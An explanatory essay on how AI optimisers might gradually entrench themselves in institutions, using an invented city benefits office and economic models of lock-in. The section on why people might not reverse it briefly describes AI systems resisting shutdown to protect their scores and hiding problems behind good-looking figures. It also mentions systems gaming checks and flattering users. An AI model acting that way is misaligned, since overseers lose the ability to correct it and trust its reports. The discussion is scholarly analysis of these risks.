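# Gradual Lock-in of Institutions by AI Systems and the Loss of Societal Diversity and Resilience

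## The claim of gradual lock-in and the terms it uses

Gradual lock-in is the hypothesis that artificial intelligence could slowly harm a society and leave it unable to repair the damage, without anyone planning this or any machine seizing power. Companies, public offices and governments adopt AI systems to raise a figure they care about, such as revenue, cases closed or fraud detected, and the systems spread because they do raise it. Meanwhile, these institutions lose the spare staff, old skills and alternative ways of working that helped people notice and undo mistakes. This loss eventually makes the systems very hard to remove, even where they do harm.

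The economic part of the idea is several decades old. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled a market in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. Early chance events can determine which technology wins, even if it is not the efficient one, and ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge it. The economist Douglass North applied the mechanism to institutions, where the high cost of negotiating a change can keep a poor arrangement in place. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds AI to North's version as a loop in which institutions shape users, users shape the AI systems that adapt to them, and those systems shape the institutions.

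### Five links and an invented city

The claim comes apart into five links, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Organisations adopt AI optimisers because these raise a measure that the people in charge care about.
2. The gains give those people more means and more reason to extend the systems.
3. Slack, cultural diversity and institutional variety shrink.
4. Errors become harder to notice and costlier to undo.
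5. The arrangement outlasts the reasons for it.

An AI optimiser is an AI system that someone has set to raise a chosen measure in one kind of task. In an invented city, a benefits office supports 60,000 households with 120 caseworkers and a budget shortfall. The council judges the office's director on one figure, the money saved by stopping fraudulent claims. The director buys a system that scores every claim from 0 to 100 for likely fraud, and the office suspends payment on any claim that scores above 80. In a year, the savings figure rises from $2 million to $5 million. That figure includes every suspended payment, even money owed to people who gave up appealing, but the purchase looks like a success to anyone who reads only the savings figure (link 1).

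The director gains standing as the number rises. Part of the saving pays for a second licence to cover childcare support, and the first year's result is the argument for buying it (link 2).

Then the council cuts the caseworkers from 120 to 45, since the software now does the sorting. Most of what the office loses is slack, meaning spare time, money, staff, skill or tolerance that nobody has committed to the current objective and that people can use to experiment or recover. For example, a caseworker can no longer spend an afternoon ringing an employer about an odd payslip. Neighbouring cities buy the same product, partly because it improves with each city that joins. The vendor has more data, the state auditor accepts its reports, and staff who know it are easy to hire. Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. A dozen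 offices that used to judge claims by their own rules now rely on one algorithm. This is an algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. It lowers institutional variety, the number of organisations that decide by different rules, on different information and under different authorities, so the city can learn much less from its eleven neighbours.

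Cultural diversity is harder to see in a benefits office, but it shows in the letters claimants write. People once explained their troubles in their own way. As claimants learn which phrasing keeps a score low, and many ask the same chatbot to supply it, their letters become more alike. The general term for this is homogenisation, which means a fall in the differences between people's expressions, ideas or decisions (link 3).

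Now suppose the system scores seasonal workers too high because their income fluctuates. A caseworker who knew the harvest calendar would have noticed the error within weeks, but few caseworkers with that knowledge remain. Comparing results with the next city doesn't help either, because its system makes errors on the same people. These are correlated errors, mistakes that several people or systems make on the same cases more often than they would by chance. They spread the harm more widely and also prevent the comparison from exposing it (link 4).

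Six years later, the budget shortfall is over. Outside auditors find that wrongful suspensions cost households $3 million a year, and recommend fewer automatic suspensions and more caseworkers. The switching cost (what a user or institution must spend in money, time and lost skill to leave a system) is $9 million and two years of backlog. The council, which budgets one year at a time, renews the contract (link 5).

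The city has failed at course correction, the process by which a society notices that an arrangement does harm and then changes it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Whoever runs the loop also needs "requisite variety", which means enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The city sensed the harm six years late, and by then it had lost most of its capacity to intervene because the caseworkers were gone.

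### Where the chain could break

Any of these links could fail in the same city. The council might return the savings to claimants instead of buying a second licence. The office could even gain slack if it kept all 120 caseworkers and gave them the difficult claims. Chin and colleagues give a real example of AI adding capacity, in which AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structures of proteins, let medical researchers do analyses they could not do before. Software also logs its scores, whereas caseworkers' hunches went unrecorded, so an auditor might find a bias sooner than before. People also push back, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, faults gradual scenarios for counting only the feedback that reinforces a risk and leaving out the resistance it provokes.

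Other recent work predicts that losses will follow the early gains. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) alters Arthur's payoff equation so that the quality of results can rise with adoption at first and then fall past a threshold, as errors multiply and people lose the ability to check them. Each user still has a reason to keep delegating even as the collective result gets worse. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes a similar pattern for employers that replace staff, with savings appearing early and capability and resilience eroding later. Resilience here is the ability to absorb a shock, keep essential functions and reorganise. Both papers describe a mechanism, but whether a given office ever reaches the threshold has to be measured.

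Losing slack and variety is a particular concern because resilience seems to depend on them. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, argues that farming and other systems that join people to nature often depend on diversity and redundancy, which a drive for short-term efficiency tends to remove. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) attributes the strength of civic institutions to their ability to adapt while staying legitimate, and argues that AI systems are likely to destroy those institutions. This conclusion is far stronger than the claim of gradual lock-in requires, because a benefits office can lose most of its ability to adapt and still pay benefits for decades.

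The full sequence is also less likely to hold than any single step in it. If each of the five steps had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold about a third of the time. The steps are not independent, since cutting caseworkers is a large part of why the errors go unnoticed, so the figure only illustrates that five plausible steps do not necessarily lead to a plausible conclusion.

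### What "narrow" means now

"Narrow" describes a system's job, which is to raise one measure in one kind of task, and implies nothing about how capable the model is. Writers on AI used to contrast narrow systems, built for one task, with a future general intelligence, but that contrast no longer fits the software. A fraud scorer that a city buys in 2026 may well be a general language model with instructions and access to the city's records, and a bank may use the same model to write code.

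This matters for the chain because a monoculture can exist beneath a variety of products. The benefits office, the appeals tribunal and the charity that helps claimants appeal might buy from three vendors and still depend on one model. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe general models as the base for countless applications, a position that gives their owners control upstream of everyone else. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. However, general models also lower one part of the switching cost, because an office whose scorer consists largely of written instructions can try them on a competitor's model in an afternoon, which was never possible with software built to order. The office would still lack the caseworkers it used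 to have.

### Three degrees of dependence

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. Douglas Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway track. The most common gauge in the world, 4 feet 8½ inches, comes from coal tramways near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson happened to have worked, although engineers have mostly preferred a broader gauge. Lock-in is a narrower term for a state that persists because leaving it has become very difficult or impossible, even when people know of a better alternative. Much of the confusion about lock-in comes from applying the term to any influence of the past.

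For AI systems it helps to separate three degrees of dependence by asking what happens when somebody tries to leave.

The city's reliance on electricity is ordinary dependence. A power cut would stop the benefits office within minutes, but nobody is forgoing a better alternative, and the city can change its supplier or repair a fault. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) remark in *Path Dependence* that in this sense everyone is locked in to eating and breathing.

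Entrenchment is reversible when giving up the AI system is painful but possible, and institutions sometimes do it. The payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, settling routine queries in under two minutes where staff had averaged eleven. The company slowed hiring and shrank its workforce. Chin and colleagues recount that service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and that the chief executive conceded the cost-cutting had gone too far and began to hire again. Reversing course was easier for Klarna than it would be for the invented city, because a company quickly notices when unhappy customers leave, while people on benefits have no other office to go to.

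Lock-in is permanent when no one in a position to act could stop using the AI system, even with all the money and effort available to them. A single office rarely reaches that point, because a city can train new caseworkers in a few years. Permanent lock-in would require something larger, such as a whole country where nobody remembers how to assess a claim by hand, no other supplier exists, and the law requires a score.

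Each degree requires its own evidence. A survey showing that nine in ten offices use AI daily establishes ordinary dependence. A council's decision to renew a contract after a damning audit is evidence of entrenchment. Nobody can directly observe permanence in a technology this young, and the nearest substitute is to track whether the means of exit (skilled staff, rival suppliers, legal authority to switch off) are disappearing. The degrees also blend into one another. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill concludes that no sharp line separates lock-in from other path dependence.

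Liebowitz and Margolis have their own three-part scheme, which sorts cases by efficiency instead of by exit. In the first degree, the past persists and does no harm. In the second, people regret a choice but could not have known better when they made it. The third covers mistakes that people fail to fix although a feasible remedy exists or once existed. Liebowitz and Margolis also use "lock-in" differently, for bad outcomes that would not cost much to leave. The invented council is in the third degree, because spending $9 million to end a harm of $3 million a year pays for itself in about three years, or somewhat longer with the backlog. Liebowitz and Margolis report finding no real third-degree case in private markets, and add that less is known outside markets, where a benefits office sits. Puffert points out that the scheme does not account for winners and losers, which matters a good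 deal here because the council would pay the $9 million while households bear the yearly $3 million in harm.

### Neighbouring claims

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, such as an abrupt takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken a society until a shock brings it down. Gradual lock-in is accumulative, but it need not end in collapse, since the benefits office could simply go on being unjust. Grey and Segerie note that such systemic risks can arise without any single AI system behaving badly. Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* describes a scenario in which millions of optimisers with simple goals together hinder repair.

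Gradual disempowerment is a related thesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. Lock-in could occur without gradual disempowerment, while some people, like the director, hold more power than before.

People can also cause lock-in on purpose. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI able to match any human at every task would make it feasible to preserve chosen values for millions of years. That scenario requires far more advanced technology, and usually someone who wants the result. *What is lock-in*, by Formation Research, a group that studies these risks, distinguishes accidental from deliberate lock-in, and lock-in that people bring about with AI's help from lock-in that AI systems lead. The city's case is accidental and led by people throughout. Robin Hanson's review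 *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* draws a related distinction between a dominant power that forbids deviation and decentralised competition in which only a few "fit" values survive. Gradual lock-in starts as competition, but the winners at link 2 may later gain the power to forbid deviation.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, each with different weaknesses, and a strong result of one kind can easily make a weak result of another seem more credible than it is. Argument can show whether each step leads to the next and what each assumes. A formal model is stricter because its result follows from stated assumptions, and a reader can change one and see whether the result still holds. But as Liebowitz and Margolis caution, that something could happen does not mean that it does. Historical cases can be studied from start to finish, and in some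 of them people escaped lock-in. None of them involved AI, however, and Jedlička uses such analogies only as a heuristic for identifying recurring patterns.

Experiments can isolate a cause by giving AI to one group and not another. They usually last only hours or weeks, so they mostly provide evidence about homogenisation and people's ability to catch errors, and hardly any about whether an arrangement persists after the reasons for it are gone. Studies of published writing and research cover millions of people over several years, but much besides AI has changed in that time. Case studies of single institutions most closely resemble the benefits office and show all five links at once. They also have the worst selection problem, because courts and journalists write up the systems that failed, while an office that tried a fraud scorer, disliked it and dropped it after a year leaves very little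 to study.

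## Arguments that the process would sustain itself, and the objections

### Goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the fact that organisations find measurable goals easier to pursue than unmeasurable ones. A police force can tell within weeks whether reported crime has fallen, but it may need years to learn whether people are safer. Sam Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020) sets out the rest of the argument as a series of premises. Machine learning is especially good at pursuing measurable goals, at least until someone finds a reliable way to make AI systems try to do what people intend. So people will build systems that pursue proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for what they care about. They will use these systems in policing, lawmaking and business, and give them more and more influence. Eventually, pursuing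 the proxies will no longer serve the real goals, and by then people will be unable to take the influence back.

Police forces have already gone through part of this process without AI. US police departments track crime with a system called CompStat, whose figures affect officers' promotion and pay. Clarke reports that cities at first became much safer, but that under-reporting then became widespread. In one year New York's reported crime was down 80 per cent, but officers interviewed put the fall at about 40 per cent. In Clarke's other, milder example, pressure to publish distorts academic research, but important work still gets done and nobody has an obviously better system. A proxy can therefore be worth keeping even after it drifts from its goal.

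The AI researcher Richard Ngo disputed nearly every step of Christiano's argument. He argued that useful technologies usually do more good than harm, and that powerful narrow AI should in many ways improve people's ability to steer their society. Google's search engine optimizes for easily measured targets, yet it has greatly improved people's access to information. Ngo also argued that a system would have to reason broadly and plan far ahead to hide the true level of crime from surveys and studies, and that a system that capable could probably learn a vague goal such as keeping people safe, much as a new employee learns a job from loose instructions. He doubted that the pressure to hand over control would be strong, since the biggest technology companies have huge cash reserves and most public institutions barely respond to pressure.

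Christiano accepted that AI would help people steer society. But he argued that human reasoning, which is now almost the only thing that steers society deliberately, will lose a growing share of that role to automated reasoning even if everyone benefits. He did not think competition had to intensify for this to happen, because organisations with measurable goals already tend to outgrow the others, and AI makes those goals even easier to pursue.

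Ngo and Christiano also disagreed about how well people could check AI systems. Ngo distinguished the easily obtained feedback used to train a system from the slower evidence people later use to judge it. Ngo argued that a system never trained on the slower evidence would have little practice at gaming it, and that thousands of researchers could spend years studying what the most powerful systems do. Christiano expected a smaller gap between the two, because developers keep looking for training methods that produce good results on the later checks. A system might also pass a one-year check and still go wrong over a longer period.

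Ngo later wrote that he had become much more sympathetic to the argument after realizing he had misread part of it. He had taken "trial and error" to describe AI systems that stumble on solutions because they lack a good model of the world. Christiano meant that people choose the systems by trial and error, and that the systems may understand the world very well. Ngo and Christiano still disagreed about which goals such training would produce.

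Ngo's dilemma is a stronger objection to the claims about the machine than to those about the organisation that buys it. In the invented city, the director could tell a general model to stop fraud without harming honest claimants, and the model might succeed, but the council would still judge the director on money saved. Link 1 therefore holds, and so does most of link 2, because a director can want a second licence without fierce competition. The argument about slower checks does challenge link 4, provided that somebody still carries out those checks.

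### Why people might not reverse it

Christiano's essay gives little explanation of why people would fail to stop the process in time, and Clarke tries to explain this with five factors. One is short-term incentives. A police chief who gives up a cheap but biased prediction tool may see reported crime rise and lose the job, so each department keeps the tool even if all of them would be better off without it. Economists call this a collective action problem. Another factor is regulatory capture, in which people who profit from the systems lobby against limits on them. Clarke also cites genuine ambiguity, because the official figures really are improving and anyone who suspects a problem has no figures to support the suspicion.

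The remaining factors are dependency and opposition. Clarke compares dependency on AI with dependency on electricity, which people would hardly give up even if research showed that it made the distant future worse. Deskilling increases dependency, since a society whose doctors and lawyers are mostly AI systems would probably close most of its medical and law schools. Opposition means that AI systems hinder people's attempts to take back influence. They might do this merely by making the figures look so good that nobody notices a problem, or they might resist being switched off because that would lower their scores.

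Incentives, capture and ambiguity explain delay, which amounts to entrenchment. Clarke relies on dependency and opposition to explain how a delay could become permanent, and the AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the essay, gave those two as his main reasons for expecting lock-in. But Clarke describes dependency inconsistently, in one place as a cause of permanence and in another as something that costly retraining could overcome. The second reading is more plausible for a single benefits office.

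Opposition is the hardest of the five to apply to an AI optimiser with a narrow task. Clarke imagines a police system that must minimise complaints by the end of each day. It would have no reason to run a long campaign to change public opinion, though it might offer better protection to people who don't complain. Ngo adds that the effects of millions of systems with different goals should mostly cancel out. This is a good reply to the idea that a whole society would drift in one direction, but a weaker one to entrenchment, because each system only has to keep its own position and a vendor's lobbyists can resist change on its behalf.

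Shah also questioned whether AI makes errors harder to find, because people can inspect a machine-learning system more easily than a human brain. Another commenter answered that anyone can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but that it is much harder to learn why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a post. Both could be right about link 4, because an auditor can search a scorer's logs while a claimant receives only a letter.

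Clarke looks for the five factors in history, and the closest match is the British colonisation of New Zealand. Guns were so valuable in war that each Māori tribe gained by trading land for them, and trade made Māori richer at first. Once the settlers were established, they turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. Clarke calls such precedents far from decisive and says that cases where the factors did not lead to lock-in still need to be sought. Without those cases, it is impossible to tell from the precedents how often the factors lead to lock-in.

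### Institutions that need people

Clarke's factors explain why people would struggle to reverse a bad arrangement. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask why arrangements are tolerable in the first place. Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
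2. People keep them in line deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems depend on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can worsen the others.
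6. If they go wrong together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to survive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Labour has received about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies therefore have to attract people both as workers and as customers, whatever their leaders' intentions. Governments need people's labour and consent in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens, a problem already seen in rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue. They add that the influence people have from being needed is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

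The benefits office is a small-scale example of this. When it had 120 caseworkers, they could apply a rule slowly if they thought it cruel, and the director would have to listen to them. Now the software applies the rule regardless of what the remaining 45 think of it.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A company can copy an AI system far faster than it can train a person, and employing people brings taxes and safety rules that largely don't apply to AI. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, and employers stop paying for the training. This gives link 3 support that the invented city does not, because the old skills begin to disappear before the software arrives.

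Kulveit and colleagues use their fifth claim to answer people who expect politics to stop the process. If voters tried to protect wages by law, companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of that profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and each success would bring them more money for the next attempt. Economic growth could hide the process, since people might become richer while their share of influence fell. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and they therefore propose measuring human influence separately from economic growth. In the harsher version, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities.

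### Whether the people in charge would lose power too

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence this way, but asks why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose it too. It assumes that their AI systems are aligned, meaning that the systems do what these people want. If wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. AI systems could invest on the owners' behalf, and governments could tax anything the systems earned for themselves at more than 50%. Truthful AI advisers would warn the leaders if they were about to lose control, and the leaders would be few enough to make a deal with each other. The essay roughly estimates that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

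One of the paper's authors, apparently Kulveit, replied that an AI system can be loyal to an institution without being loyal to the person at its head. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Shareholders also depend on the state, because owning shares means little unless a state enforces the owner's rights. The author also argued that wealth doesn't protect anyone from cultural influence, giving the example of anonymous accounts, run by people with hardly any money, that affect what Elon Musk thinks.

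Another participant objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was overthrown, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual slide. The history therefore supports the idea that rulers can keep their titles after losing their power, but it gives much less support to the idea that they wouldn't notice the loss.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to make the best case against its own position. It describes a scenario with about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds more that adapt their products. Customers might come to prefer systems that flatter them. Truthful systems would make the companies look bad, so fewer companies would offer them, and company leaders might end up believing their own products. The essay calls this scenario coherent and more convincing than expected, but still less worrying than AI that actively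 seeks power.

Even if the objection succeeds completely, it could change very little for gradual lock-in, since people like the director can gain from the process. The essay even describes the process as much more convincing if a small group keeps its power. That leaves links 1 to 3 intact and strengthens link 2. The essay's more important argument is that refusing to hand decisions to aligned and more competent AI could be a grave mistake. If the systems serve people better, an arrangement that lasts because people keep choosing it is not lock-in.

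The essay also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with better knowledge and more capable AI to help, which bears directly on links 4 and 5. Clarke had considered the same question and was unsure, because rapid change may alert people but leave them too little time, while slow change may produce warnings that they ignore. Link 3 also matters, because extra time helps an institution only if it still has people who can investigate a warning and the authority to act on it.

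### Accumulating harms and resistance

In Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, smaller harms lead to collapse, even if AI does not replace most human work. Jedlička summarises these harms as manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and the loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. The reasoning is that a society can usually absorb one such harm, but each makes the next harder to absorb. For example, a public that no longer trusts official information will respond badly to a cyberattack on its banks.

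Jedlička objects that the accounts of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. People act on their interpretation of what is happening to them, which can change the outcome. For example, a rumour that a bank is failing can ruin a sound bank. In the same way, he argues, fear of advanced AI could provoke a political response strong enough to redirect its development before the feared technology exists. He calls this a "social singularity".

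He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He concedes that the direct effect of these attacks was often short-lived. But he thinks today's skilled professionals may be better placed to organise, and unions and protesters are already contesting AI. There is less reason for hope at the benefits office, because its claimants are poor, scattered and afraid of losing their payments.

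His charge is too strong when applied to Kulveit and colleagues. They ask whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it, and their account of money flowing into politics is a reason, though perhaps a bad one, for expecting resistance to fail. Clarke's account of regulatory capture also begins with somebody trying to impose limits. But none of these accounts includes an estimate of how strong the resistance would be compared with the pressure against it.

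Some of the mechanisms Jedlička describes would help lock-in persist. He expects that workers, suppliers and investors who depend on AI could form an "AI-loyalist" bloc to defend it, and that governments could suppress a revolt and delay change for decades. He also includes lock-in itself among the mechanisms that shape the future, and attributes it more to sunk costs, routines and coordination than to technical merit. He mainly objects to the assumption that the process would be smooth, and allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long period before sudden unrest interrupts them.

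This does not affect links 1 and 2, but it makes link 5 a contest with an uncertain result. His point about different regimes affects link 3. The European Union has strong traditions of market regulation and workers' rights, China's ruling party keeps tight control over deployment, and the United States has mostly avoided binding rules. If these differences last, institutional variety could survive between countries even while it shrinks within them. People in one country could then see that another had managed without a particular system, though they would still need the means to follow its example.

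### Expertise, decisions and isolation

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey describe how AI could also weaken institutions from within. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and routines of a field such as medicine, which organisations such as hospitals put into practice.

Hartzog and Silbey's first concern is losing expertise. When one employee takes over from another, knowledge passes between them and the newcomer adapts it to new circumstances. Replacing the employee with software ends that handover. They expect harm whether or not the software works well. If it does, people lose practice and the organisation values them less. Somebody has to find and repair any mistakes it makes, with fewer skilled colleagues to help.

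Hartzog and Silbey also argue that AI removes the points in a decision at which people reflect and object. When an insurer's software refuses to cover a medical bill, the patient may learn only that the cost has gone up. The rule behind the refusal is hidden in the software, so neither patients nor staff can easily challenge it. Hartzog and Silbey contrast this with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders and did not report what turned out to be a false warning of American missiles. They argue that an AI system's objection carries no weight because the system has nothing to lose by objecting. Their claim that AI rarely produces truly original ideas is out of date, but the argument about Petrov does not depend on it.

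The third concern is isolation. Institutions need people who can disagree and still work together, and Hartzog and Silbey expect AI to replace many of the conversations in which people learn to do so. They cite a survey of workers who had received "workslop", AI output that creates more work for the recipient. Of these workers, 54 per cent came to see the colleague who sent it as less creative and 42 per cent as less trustworthy. This is the least supported of the three concerns, because lower opinions of colleagues are weak evidence that an institution will break down.

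Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson make a more hopeful proposal. They would allow AI into a bureaucracy if people remain clearly accountable, staff can verify that the system works, and the system does not damage the office's legitimacy or its care for what it manages. Hartzog and Silbey reply that such safeguards tend to weaken when people are under pressure to make money or finish quickly. Their reply thus depends on links 1 and 2, and an office whose leaders answered for wrongful suspensions as well as savings might well keep its safeguards.

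Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, argues in an abstract printed beside theirs in *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* that they measure AI's effects against an ideal of how institutions should work, although real courts, universities and newspapers fall well short of it. Paul Horwitz, reviewing both papers for Jotwell in 2026, quotes Perlman's example of people who cannot afford a lawyer, for whom the alternative to imperfect help from AI is often no help at all. Horwitz himself compares AI to an accelerant poured on a house that is already burning, because he thinks commitment to institutions was declining before AI arrived.

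Horwitz reads the dispute as one between ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which Perlman favours, and precaution against a catastrophic and irreversible loss. Precaution makes most sense if the loss is irreversible, which is the claim Hartzog and Silbey support least. They give reasons to expect institutions to become rigid and lose legitimacy, but a rigid institution can sometimes be reformed.

Perlman's question changes what would count as evidence for links 3 and 4. If the city's 120 caseworkers had taken eight months over each appeal and had misjudged seasonal workers themselves, the software should be compared with that office. The question is a weaker objection to link 5, because a scorer can be better than the old office when the city buys it and still be the wrong choice six years later, when a better method exists and too few people remain to switch to it.

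## Formal models of how a choice or belief becomes fixed

A fraud scorer could remain in use after it stops being useful, partly because so many offices already use it. A formal model can show how strong that effect has to be to keep the scorer in use, under the model's assumptions. Arthur built the standard model for choices between technologies. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer one for beliefs that people and an AI system learn from each other.

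### A queue of buyers

In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and half of them naturally prefer A while the other half prefer B. Each buyer compares what the two technologies are worth at that moment, takes the better one and keeps it for good. To any buyer, a technology is worth

basic value + r × (number of earlier buyers who chose it)

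where r is the extra value that each earlier buyer adds. The basic value depends on the buyer's taste.

Suppose each kind of buyer prefers its own technology by 10 units, and r is 0.1. At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each buyer, like a running tally of coin tosses. If the lead reaches 100, A's popularity is worth 100 × 0.1 = 10 units more than B's, which cancels the preference of the buyers who like B. Once the lead passes 100, they choose A as well, so the lead can only grow and the market is locked in.

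By a standard result about random walks, it takes an average of about 100², or 10,000, buyers for either technology to get 100 ahead. From a lead of d, the next buyer moves the lead to d + 1 or d − 1 with equal probability, and the squares of those two numbers average d² + 1, so the squared lead grows by an average of one per buyer. If r is only 0.02, the necessary lead is 500 and the average wait is 250,000 buyers. If r is zero (constant returns), no lead affects what anyone buys, and each technology ends up with about half the market. Popularity can even reduce a technology's value. Arthur (1983) presents an earlier version of the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* and gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Buyers then favour whichever technology is behind, and both survive.

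In the worked example, early luck strongly affects which technology wins. Each starts with an even chance, but once A is 50 buyers ahead, its chance of winning is 75 per cent. Subsidising the technology that has fallen behind may achieve nothing, and Arthur compares such a policy to a razor's edge. When A leads by 300 buyers, even those who like B get 20 units more from A, and those who like A get 40 more. A subsidy of 15 units for B would therefore change nobody's choice, while one of 45 would send everyone to B.

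Luck matters much less if the two groups differ in size. The technical appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives a formula for unequal groups. If 51 per cent of buyers prefer A and a technology needs a lead of 100 to win, A wins about 98 per cent of the time. If each earlier buyer adds a full unit of value, so that a lead of 10 is enough, A wins only about 60 per cent of the time. Luck therefore decides the outcome mainly when popularity adds value quickly or when tastes are almost evenly divided.

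### Keyboards and railway tracks

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, applied similar reasoning to the typewriter. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine by trial and error to stop its typebars from jamming. Rival machines soon avoided jams in other ways, and some had an "Ideal" keyboard whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Then inventors developed touch typing for QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

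David attributes the lock-in of the QWERTY keyboard to three conditions: keyboards had to match typists' skills, each new user made the system cheaper for others, and retraining was expensive. Manufacturers had become able to fit almost any keyboard at little cost, but typists could not easily learn a new layout, so manufacturers built machines with the layout typists already knew.

Economists dispute whether QWERTY's dominance did much harm. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who retrained on the 1932 Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost within ten days of work. Liebowitz and Margolis consider those experiments dubious. According to Puffert, they cite other studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent, too little to justify retraining, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10 per cent. QWERTY would belong in Liebowitz and Margolis's third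 degree of path dependence, a mistake with a feasible remedy, if the Navy's figures were right. If the 2 to 6 per cent figures are right, it is at worst in the second degree, a regrettable choice that is not worth reversing. Puffert accepts that switching would probably cost more than it gained, but notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation of how typing lessons helped QWERTY to win. The case is therefore good evidence that an early lead can last a century, though it does little to show that the result was costly.

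Railway gauges provide better evidence of cost. In the late 1830s many engineers wanted broader track for more powerful locomotives, and by the 1860s others favoured narrow track that could curve around mountains. A new region's gauge often depended on who happened to be in charge, and later lines matched their neighbours. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s, but settled on one soon after demand for long-distance traffic grew. Spain still has a different gauge from France because conversion would cost about $5 billion. Puffert finds that wherever a region did standardise, it chose one of the earliest gauges. He blames the costly variety of gauges more on builders' inability to foresee long-distance networks than on market failure. The case shows that having many systems is not always better than having one.

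### Foresight and ownership

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), also challenge the theory, using another of Arthur's examples, in which all buyers have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 units to the first buyer and gains 1 unit with every ten purchases. Technology B is worth only 4 units at first but gains 3 with every ten purchases. Each buyer chooses A, so nobody buys B. After 90 purchases, A is worth 19 units to the next buyer, but B would have been worth 31 if those purchases had been of B instead.

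Liebowitz and Margolis reply that a remediable mistake of this kind can occur only if somebody knows how good B could become and still fails to profit from it. An owner of B could pay people to adopt it early and charge later buyers more. On Arthur's figures, the owner would have to pay about 6 units to each of the first ten buyers and 3 to each of the next ten, or 90 in all, to make B as attractive as A, and could then stop paying.

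They use home video to show that an early lead does not save a product that lacks something customers want. Sony's Betamax recorders had almost no competition in the US for nearly two years. But in 1977 the electronics company RCA introduced VHS machines that could record for four hours, and VHS outsold Betamax within months. Puffert reports other research in which popularity still played a part, because manufacturers and shops increasingly backed VHS when they saw others doing so. He also argues that foresight is usually poor when a technology is new, so people can end up with the worse option even though no one ignored an obvious chance to profit.

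### Why politics may be harder to reverse

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues that these market remedies work much less well for political institutions. An investor can buy a promising technology, but nobody can patent a better benefits system and collect the gains. Most political activity also depends on what others do, since joining a small party or campaign is often pointless unless many others join. Groups that overcome this problem tend to last. In a study Pierson cites, 19 of 40 large American membership associations founded before 1900 kept more than one per cent of the population as members for at least five decades.

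Power can also reinforce itself. A group that wins office can change the rules in its own favour, turning a small advantage into a large one. Laws bind even people who dislike them, and lawmakers often make them hard to repeal in case opponents win the next election.

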